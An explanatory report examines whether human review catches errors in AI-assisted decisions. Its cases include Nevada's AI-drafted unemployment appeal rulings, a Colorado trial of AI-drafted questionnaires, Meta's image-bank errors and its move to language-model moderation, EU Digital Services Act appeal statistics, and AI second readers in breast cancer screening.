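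Two referees from the same office may misread the law in the same way, so the sample should include appeals in which a court later reversed the referee. Testers can use those appeals to check whether the tool follows the referee's reading of the law or the court's. They should also score the law a draft cites and its use of documents separately from its result, since a draft can reach the right result for a bad reason.

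The drafts are only half of the system, and DETR would need to test the referees as well. In a planted-error test, it could give referees drafts for closed appeals, some with a wrong statute or a missing document, and count how many they catch. Let d be the share of drafts that are wrong, m the referees' miss rate, and s the share of sound drafts that referees make wrong by changing them. Then:

final error rate = d·m + (1 − d)·s

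Suppose that referees who write rulings from scratch get 5 percent of them wrong. Suppose also that 10 percent of AI drafts are wrong and that referees introduce errors into 1 percent of the correct ones. To keep the final error rate from exceeding 5 percent, referees must catch at least 59 percent of the wrong drafts. If they catch only 30 percent, the error rate rises to 7.9 percent, and the state issues wrong rulings faster than before.

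Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that states should deploy such tools only after establishing that they are at least as good as a human. She is also one of the researchers who ran the Colorado trial.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI tool for fact-finding, an early stage of an unemployment claim. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions before deciding whether the worker qualifies. The trial covered the drafting of those questions, not appeals or AI-written rulings, so it can't show whether Nevada's tool works.

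The researchers built the tool with Colorado's labour department, after watching adjudicators copy questions from private collections built up over years. One language model suggests topics, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator chooses among these or writes other instructions, and a second model drafts the questions. Both were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that could run on the state's secure system. The researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples, based on questions written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Much stronger models exist now, so the trial is better evidence of how people handle AI drafts than of how good the drafts can be.

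Eight adjudicators took part. The researchers drew 200 past claims at random from about 94,000 in which the worker had resigned, and gave each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Every adjudicator handled ten claims a week and alternated weekly between working with the tool and working alone; the starting condition was assigned at random. This let the researchers compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, which mattered because adjudicators differed so much. The trial produced 788 sets of questions.

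Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared the questionnaires. They saw two at a time for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and said which would be better to send. Some pairs included the questionnaire the department had originally sent, or one the model had written with no human editing.

Adjudicators who used the tool were only 4 seconds faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.8). Some easy claims went faster, but in complex ones, editing took up the time the tool had saved. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool, 4.3 instead of 3.8. The judges showed no clear preference between questionnaires written with and without the tool (p = 0.37, from 750 comparisons).

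The tool looked better on other measures. All eight adjudicators called it useful, and six said they would use it regularly. The judges preferred the model's unedited questionnaires in 54 percent of comparisons and the department's originals in 31 percent. Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the historical questionnaires, but there were only 90 comparisons, and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.1).

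The trial's control group explains most of the contradiction. Adjudicators working without the tool also beat the department's records, and by a wider margin, 56 percent to 26. They may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, or taken more care because they knew someone would judge their work. They also had no backlog, and their screen laid out each claim conveniently. Any of these differences could produce an improvement on past practice that is wrongly credited to an AI tool.

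The trial included only eight adjudicators, whom the department did not select at random, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Some users may have benefited. Two adjudicators said that the tool often helped them find new topics, and the judges strongly preferred what those two wrote with it. Their questionnaires had been worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. This suggests that such tools might help weaker or newer staff, but the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because it concerns only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers.

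The evidence Nevada has published for its tool consists of tests on old appeals, state workers' opinions and estimates of time saved. In Colorado, comparisons with past work and users' opinions both favoured a tool that did no better than unaided staff. Vendors who demonstrated products to the researchers talked almost entirely about speed.

### How often people correct the software

Colorado's adjudicators sent 22 percent of the drafts unchanged, discarded about 1 percent and edited the rest. The judges preferred the edited questionnaires to the model's unedited ones (p < 0.001, from 202 comparisons), so human review improved the drafts in this case. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though they warn that habits may change over a longer period.

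The result is encouraging, but on average the adjudicators' edits only brought the drafts up to the standard of what they wrote alone. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so it is unknown how often adjudicators miss them. A vague question is also easier to spot than a well-written legal argument that rests on the wrong section of the law.

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. Second, the policies give agencies and vendors a reason to adopt faulty tools, since a person is formally responsible for each decision. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its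 planned oversight works, and have the public review that evidence, before it adopts an algorithm.

Green's argument is consistent with the record of Michigan's MiDAS investigators and with experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions from software. Magesh and colleagues cite a trial in which software engineers with AI help wrote code with more security flaws but were more confident that it had none. In another trial they cite, AI-written clinical notes were often better than doctors' own, but they were prone to factual errors and did not clearly save time.

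Other evidence suggests that human reviewers don't always defer to algorithms. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff saw a computed risk score for each family, but a technical fault had made some scores wrong. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands on advice in public-sector decisions and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert, though people sometimes followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype.

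These results are compatible with a narrower version of Green's claim. The Allegheny staff had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. MiDAS investigators had case information too, but averaging wages was normal practice at their agency. People seem able to correct software when they have independent information that conflicts with its mistake, but they are much less likely to do so when they share the assumptions built into it or have nothing to compare its output with.

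### What a Nevada referee is likely to catch

A referee in Nevada has independent information because they were at the hearing. If a draft omits a witness or has a worker admitting something they denied, the referee has a good chance of noticing, especially if the draft arrives while the hearing is still fresh. Stanfield made this argument to Route Fifty. It is the best argument for the sign-off, but it applies mainly to facts.

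The tool could make referees less independent on questions of law over time. Stanfield described it as "somewhat of a training tool" that could find law a referee might never have seen, so that the referee "won't have to research law as intensively". Referees who used to search for the relevant rule will now check whether the rule in the draft supports the ruling. They can catch a statute that obviously doesn't apply this way, but are unlikely to notice one that the draft should have cited and didn't. If new referees learn the law partly from the drafts, they will also learn the tool's misreadings and become more likely to make the same errors.

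Courts give only partial protection. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. A factual error in a decision the referee signs may therefore stand even if the worker sues. Courts can more freely correct a misreading of the law, but only in the cases people bring.

Referees also have to be willing to disagree with the tool. State senator Skip Daly worries that people will grow comfortable with it. Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes a bottleneck in a process designed for speed. DETR has promised to investigate every disagreement. Referees have a reason to report the tool's faults if the investigation looks for them, but if they feel that they are being investigated themselves, it is easier to sign the draft.

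DETR could also look for systematic errors by categorizing the disagreements, as Social Security's Appeals Council did with remands. But a drop in disagreements could mean either better drafts or less attentive referees. DETR could tell which by planting a few known errors in the drafts each month, provided that someone removed the errors before any ruling went out.

Canada has so far avoided the problem. Members of its Social Security Tribunal, which hears appeals about federal benefits, don't use AI to analyse evidence or make decisions, according to the tribunal's *The Social Security Tribunal’s use of AI*. They give up any time savings, and a member can still repeat their own misreading of the law from case to case, but it won't spread to every other member through a shared draft.

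### What the law asks of human reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Another EU rule bars large online platforms from settling users' complaints solely by automated means.

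Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a signature were enough to avoid the rule, any organisation could do so by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities have therefore advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that token review doesn't count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By that reasoning, an AI draft that officials almost always sign might also count as an automated decision.

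Colorado's SB 26-189 puts more weight on telling people about automation. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers automated technology in "consequential decisions". It replaces a 2024 act that would have required organisations to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year. The new law drops both requirements and focuses on notice and disclosure, according to a National Law Review (2026) survey of state AI laws. Notice helps people decide whether to challenge a decision. But the change looks like a loss for finding systematic errors, because an annual assessment might have found an error that no individual could see from their own case.

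California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, addresses the reviewer's work most directly, though only in employment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and tell the employee so. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it, according to Hunton's *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation* (2026).

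The act is weaker on what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may use the same data the system used, or other relevant information such as evaluations and work product, according to a separate National Law Review (2026) article on the act. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner records an employee as idle for two hours a day, and the software recommends dismissal. A manager who checks only the scanner's log can honestly corroborate the recommendation, even though talking to the employee's supervisor might have revealed that the scanner is broken. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawyers' summaries of the signed act mention only corroboration.

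Enforcement is also limited. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act against employers, with a penalty of $500 per violation, but employees can't sue for lost wages under the act. They have a right, however, to a description of the data about them that the system used, which could help them spot a fault like the broken scanner.

All three laws apply case by case, and an organisation could comply with each of them even if its reviewers missed most of the software's errors. A legislature that took Green's advice would also require the organisation to measure and publish how often its reviewers miss errors. Nevada may have an opportunity to do so in the 2027 session, when state senator Dina Neal, whose earlier bill on AI oversight failed, plans to introduce another.

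## Appeals against content removal on Meta's platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to find copies of images that its reviewers have rejected, so one reviewer's decision can remove a picture from many accounts. People whose posts are removed can appeal to Meta. If Meta rejects the appeal, they can ask the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, to take the case. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations.

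### How one mistake spread through an image bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment containing a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta deleted the comment 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the deletion to a reviewer who had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of images connected with criminal organisations.

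Meta calls these lists Media Matching Service banks. When reviewers decide a picture belongs in a bank, software converts it into a string of data called a hash and looks for the same picture elsewhere. Depending on the action Meta has set for that bank, the software deletes the post, puts a warning screen over it, or leaves it alone if the bank lists acceptable pictures. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts, which is probably how the software reached a comment from 2020.

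People, not the hash-matching system, judged what the cartoon meant. As a safeguard, Meta required two reviewers to agree before a picture was added to a bank in this policy area, so either two people misjudged the cartoon or the safeguard didn't work. Deleting one comment by mistake would have been a random error, but adding the cartoon to the bank made the error systematic.

Of the 215 people who appealed the removal of their copy of the cartoon, 210 (98 percent) won. The reviewer who rejected the Colombian user's appeal dropped the original reason for removal, support for a criminal organisation, and kept the comment down for inciting violence instead. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong. After the Board chose the case, Meta restored all the copies and cancelled the strikes, which are marks against an account that can add up to a ban.

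Around the time Meta removed the user's comment, its monitoring alerted an engineering team to the number of removals and successful appeals. But when the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and the picture was still in the bank. As with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt, a successful appeal fixed one person's case but not the cause of the error.

It matters little here which people appealed, as with the fraud findings that Michigan's computer made alone. All the posts contained the same picture, so most of the removals that nobody appealed were probably wrong too, apart from a few posts with a threatening caption. Meta counted the removals but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

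### Using appeals to switch off a faulty entry

The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked picture whose removals are often appealed and often overturned on appeal. It also asked Meta to limit how long a mistaken entry stays in the bank after an alert, and to publish the rate of mistaken entries for each content policy.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first recommendation could achieve. Suppose a bank wrongly deletes 10,000 copies of a picture as people upload them, and one owner in 50 appeals. If 98 percent of those 200 appeals succeed, Meta restores 196 posts and leaves 9,804 down. Now suppose the tenth successful appeal suspends the picture's entry. It takes about 510 deletions to produce ten successful appeals, so if Meta decides appeals quickly, some 9,500 deletions never happen. If someone then removes the picture from the bank and restores every copy,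 the other owners don't need to appeal.

The benefit is smaller when a bank searches old posts, because it may delete thousands of copies before anyone can complain. Suspending the entry then only restores the posts sooner. A threshold of ten would also miss a wrong entry that affected 300 people, since only six of them would appeal at the same rate.

Meta accepted the recommendation in part. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page last updated in June 2023, Meta explained that different teams run different banks and would make the change at different speeds. Some teams were already using an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough. For some older banks, staff removed heavily appealed items within 48 hours. Reviewers could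 also move a wrongly banked picture to an "ignore" bank, so that Meta's software would take no action on it in future.

Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks. It argued that figures for the banks alone would mislead people, because a later stage may correct an earlier error. That objection is fair if a bank's error rate is presented as the error rate of the whole system. But in the cartoon case, the later stages restored some posts without correcting the error in the bank, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens without figures. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had complained in its comment on the case that Meta published little about the banks (CDT, 2022).

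A circuit breaker works only if someone reviews the appeals. In a later case, a user reported an explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure on Instagram. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board took the case. Meta can't learn from an unreviewed appeal whether its first decision was right, and if it counts the appeal as failed, that decision will look better than it was.

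### Language models in place of reviewers

The appeals exposed the bad bank entry because human reviewers looked at the cartoon again and mostly disagreed with the people who had added it to the bank. Meta is now giving much of its reviewing to AI, and announced in March 2026 that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta expects them to handle repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic images, and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods.

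In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wants AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, which would be before the March announcement. It isn't clear how many of the replaced reviews were appeals. The Financial Times's sources said that Meta wanted the savings to help pay for its AI investments, which the company denies.

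Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. Neither of its March announcements includes the same promise for appeals over a single post, the kind that exposed the cartoon's entry in the bank.

If a language model had handled those 215 appeals and had taken the cartoon as praise for violence, it would probably have rejected nearly all of them, since the picture was the same each time. The overturn rate for the bank entry would then have been close to zero, and the alert that Meta's engineers ignored would never have gone off. But a model that understood the joke would have restored every post, including the Colombian user's, which a human reviewer got wrong. A model is likely to be more consistent than a group of reviewers, which helps or hurts depending on whether it interprets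 the picture correctly.

According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in past appeals. These decisions are a sensible source because they include many corrected mistakes. The 210 successful cartoon appeals, for example, would teach a model that the picture is allowed. But like Nevada's tool, the models could also learn mistakes that reviewers had repeated. As models take over more of the reviewing, people will make fewer new decisions that could teach the models about new jokes, slang or political symbols.

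### What Meta's accuracy figures cover

The March announcements included results from early tests. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's reviewers, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating the most frequently copied celebrities fell by over 80 percent.

Before deploying a model, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It says a model must consistently do better than the current methods and staff keep tracking its accuracy afterwards. These are good practices, but Meta has not published the number of test cases, the results for each language, or how it decides who is right when the model and the reviewers disagree. If the experienced reviewers' answer always counts as correct, a model that misreads a rule the same way they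 do will be marked correct.

In June Meta told the Financial Times that its language models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations. At that rate, if reviewers got 10,000 of 100,000 cases wrong, the models would still get 8,700 wrong. How the errors are distributed could matter more than the total. Thousands of tired or hurried reviewers make different mistakes, whereas a single model that can't recognise a certain kind of satire may delete it everywhere. Total errors could fall by 13 percent while people who post that satire have many more posts wrongly removed than before.

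The tests may not apply to the model now in use. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but according to The Decoder it recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It isn't clear which model the 13 percent figure refers to. Some employees told the Financial Times that the models still hid or removed harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

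The Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the plan with reservations in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They accept that better models could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers from seeing terrible material. But they warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language, and they ask Meta to publish its test results so outsiders can see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

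Meta publishes one measure that doesn't depend on anyone appealing. It samples the content it has removed or otherwise acted on, and people label each sampled item as a violation or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of actions that were correct, at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

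For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, as quoted by Social Media Today. Instagram's figure has therefore probably improved while Meta was introducing language models. This is some evidence that the models help, but Meta also changed its enforcement in other ways, and the figures don't separate decisions by language models from those by older software or people.

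Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content posted that quarter. Because Meta removes less than 1 percent of posts, a tenth of its removals could still be wrong. The precision figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed.

A random sample of this kind gives a good estimate of the overall error rate but is a poor way to find one bad bank entry. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports Meta's count of 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for that same quarter. These counts and the precision figures imply around half a billion removals in total. If a single bank entry had caused 50,000 of them, a sample of 10,000 removals would contain about one, along with roughly a thousand other mistakes. The person who labelled it would have no reason to suspect 49,999 more like it. Grouping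 appeals by picture would reveal the fault at once, provided someone decided those appeals correctly.

Breaking the figures down by type of rule would help a little. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates wrongful removals by measuring precision separately for each type of harm, such as spam or incitement, and adding up the results. So Meta already has some of the detail that its headline averages leave out. An average can also hide a short burst of errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a software bug in late 2025 that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period, but doesn't give a total or explain the cause or how Meta found it.

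In the same reports, Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, its estimate of how often people see content that breaks a rule. Prevalence should show what enforcement has missed. If similar models both remove posts and measure prevalence, they may overlook the same posts, which would make the estimate too low. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from about 0.10 percent to about 0.07 percent in the first half of 2026. The reduction may be real, but it would be more convincing if Meta confirmed that people had labelled the samples. A change in labelling can change such figures substantially. At the end of 2025, Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

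### The Board's decision on disabled accounts

Losing an account is much worse than losing a post, since it can cut people off from friends, photographs and customers. The Oversight Board ruled on a permanent ban for the first time in June 2026, in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts had shown a journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

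It criticised Meta for acting so late. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew, and internal reviewers first removed only a post that insulted her. They found the two threats after she complained again. An appeal system for people whose posts are removed would not have exposed this mistake, because the account holder had no reason to complain that his threats were still online.

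The case also attracted more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said someone had hacked their account and got it banned. Many believed no person had looked at their appeal, and some said they were rejected within moments.

These allegations come from people who chose to comment. People whose appeals had succeeded, or who knew they deserved a ban, had little reason to write, and the Board called the accounts of instant rejections anecdotal. A quick rejection suggests that software made the decision but doesn't prove it. The comments also conflict with Meta's statement in March that people make the final decision on these appeals, though both could be true if the commenters lost their accounts before then or if only some appeals reach a person. Still, when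 many strangers report the same unlikely accusation, Meta should check for a common cause. It could draw a random sample of accounts banned for child exploitation and have specialists review each one without seeing the software's reasoning.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations. It said an appeal isn't effective if a company just runs the decision through the same automated process again. It also said that users should be able to explain in writing why they think the decision is wrong, that people should review borderline cases first, and that platforms should disclose what part automation played.

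User explanations and human review are separate ways to improve appeals. A model that reviews the same post twice will usually make the same decision both times. A note explaining that a hacker made the post gives the model new information. A human reviewer may notice something that the model can't.

Meta has to respond to the Oversight Board's formal recommendations but not to its principles. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reported that it was unclear whether Meta planned any substantial change. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later cases about accounts.

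### The European rule against fully automated complaint decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits how far platforms can automate appeals. The act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users the right to complain to a platform about its decisions on their posts and accounts. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and a platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

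The rule doesn't specify how much a person has to do. A strict reading requires someone to consider every complaint, while a looser one could let software decide most complaints as long as staff monitor the system and step in when necessary. The strict reading could easily lead to token sign-offs, even though it sounds safer. A supervisor who closely reviews a random sample and groups the reversals by cause might well be better at finding systematic errors. A supervisor who only watches a dashboard would neither give individual complaints human consideration nor find systematic errors.

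No regulator seems to have announced a finding against a platform under Article 20(6). In January 2026, Pascal Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission how it checks and enforces the ban, in a written question titled *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Outsiders can't easily check compliance, because a user whose complaint is rejected can't see whether anyone read it.

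In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process didn't let users explain their case or add evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Ireland's regulator had passed on dozens of user complaints. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has already changed its tools to comply. The finding doesn't address who decides appeals, but what users can submit can affect those decisions. If the Colombian user had been able to write that the cartoon was a protest against police violence, the appeal reviewer might not have taken it for incitement.

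### What complaint figures show about systematic errors

The same law requires platforms to report on the complaints they receive. Since the Act took effect, platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally, according to the European Commission. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. These platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome.

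| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Apart from YouTube and Snapchat, the large social platforms reversed between 30 and 46 percent of the decisions users appealed. Facebook and Instagram appear to fall within this range. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes. The platforms define complaints differently, so comparisons are rough.

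Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. But the rate also depends on who complains and how the platform reviews complaints, as with overturn rates in Medicare Advantage. SHEIN and Google Shopping may reverse so many decisions partly because sellers can correct a listing and then complain.

A reversal rate also doesn't show whether mistakes share a cause. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 complaints and reverse 400 decisions. The 400 mistakes on the first platform are unrelated, while 300 of those on the second come from a single entry in an image bank. Both have a reversal rate of 40 percent, but the second could prevent most of its mistakes by correcting that entry. To find this out, its staff would have to code reversals by cause, such as a bank entry, rule or model version, as Social Security's Appeals Council coded remands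 by cause. A cluster of reversals with the same cause is strong evidence of a systematic error, but finding no cluster is weak evidence against such an error if reviewers share the original decider's mistake.

A falling reversal rate is just as ambiguous. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported illegal posts to large platforms and complained when it disagreed with their decisions. According to Arimont, 24 percent of these complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2 percent in 2025. Platforms may have made fewer mistakes the first time, HateAid may have brought harder cases, or the platforms' review of complaints may have got worse. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent review of the rejected complaints.

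Platforms can also suspend users who keep making plainly unfounded complaints. They did so about 1.65 million times in the same six months, including 1.52 million times on YouTube. Many of those complaints probably were unfounded. But someone who is repeatedly affected by the same faulty rule will keep complaining, and if the reviewers make the same error, every complaint will look unfounded, so the platform could suspend the people best placed to report the problem.

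### Findings of outside dispute bodies

Users in the EU who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes and decided against the platform in 85.5 percent of them.

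That percentage partly reflects which users persist. It may also include cases that a platform lost by default. Appeals Centre Europe, which published its *Transparency Report* in 2026, is one of these bodies and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its first report showed that it had overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on, some of them only because the platform had sent no content to review, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. A default ruling may be fair to the user, but it doesn't show that the platform judged the post wrongly.

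The centre's rulings on posts it has seen are more informative. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, the centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026), reports that it disagreed with platforms in 70 percent of cases where they had left up posts reported as hate speech. Three civil society groups submitted more than 1,000 disputes about content that platforms had left up, and the centre overturned 68 percent of the decisions it reviewed. Hughes has an interest in showing that his organisation is needed, and the groups chose disputes they expected to win, so these rates don't apply to hate speech in general. But the groups' disputes revealed a pattern that a single user would miss, with certain harmful posts about the issues the groups work on repeatedly getting past the platforms' checks.

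The centre has identified the pattern, but its rulings don't bind the platforms, and Hughes says the posts are still online in the vast majority of these cases. The centre sent the case studies to the board of national regulators that reports on systemic risks under the Act. Regulators have some means of applying pressure, because the Act lists carrying out such rulings as one way for platforms to reduce those risks.

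Disputes over account suspensions have fared worse. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind, about two thirds of all eligible disputes from individuals. It could base its decision on the case material in fewer than 150 of these, because platforms usually could not or would not send the content. Hughes says that platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are now working on a common standard.

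The standard should also cover an account's earlier strikes. The centre asks only for the most recent post the platform acted on. A person who lost an account after several strikes might have deserved the last strike but received an earlier one because of a faulty image bank, and the centre would never see the earlier mistake.

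## Replacing the second reader in breast screening

Breast screening decisions can be checked against later cancer diagnoses, including those in women whose mammogram (breast x-ray) looked clear. This is a firmer test than an outside body's ruling against a platform, which is still an opinion about a post. Screening programmes in many countries also have a second radiologist read every mammogram, and trials of tens of thousands of women have tested replacing some or all of those second readings with AI.

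### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

Radiologists in the Swedish trials described below found about five cancers for every 1,000 women screened. A radiologist who reads hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal, will sometimes overlook a small tumour. A second reading raises the number of cancers found by 6 to 15 percent, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, and is standard in more than 27 European countries. The main reason to automate the second reading is a shortage of radiologists.

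Programmes differ in how they settle disagreements. In Sweden, if either reader sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some British services send only disagreements to a panel, while others send every case that either reader flags.

The human second reader is not always independent of the first. In four of the five British services that Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. A reader who knows that a colleague has cleared a case may look less carefully, which would make the two readers' errors correlated.

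### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) involved 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each x-ray, the hospital's image system randomly assigned the examination either to two radiologists without AI or to AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

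In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which turned out to be 7 percent of the group's examinations. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves. For the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

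| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled but had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

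Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them only does damage. Reassuringly, the AI group had no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. But a count of cancers found at screening can't show how many the readers missed.

### Interval cancers as an independent outcome

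An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Symptoms usually lead to the diagnosis and a biopsy confirms it, so it doesn't depend on the judgment of the radiologist or the AI. Interval cancers are therefore an independent outcome for women whom screening cleared. Screening trials otherwise provide no information about whether these women had cancer.

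MASAI's researchers followed the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that standard.

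The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* overstates what the trial showed. If the two screening methods were equally good, a gap in missed cancers at least as large as the trial's would occur by chance about four times in ten (p = 0.41).

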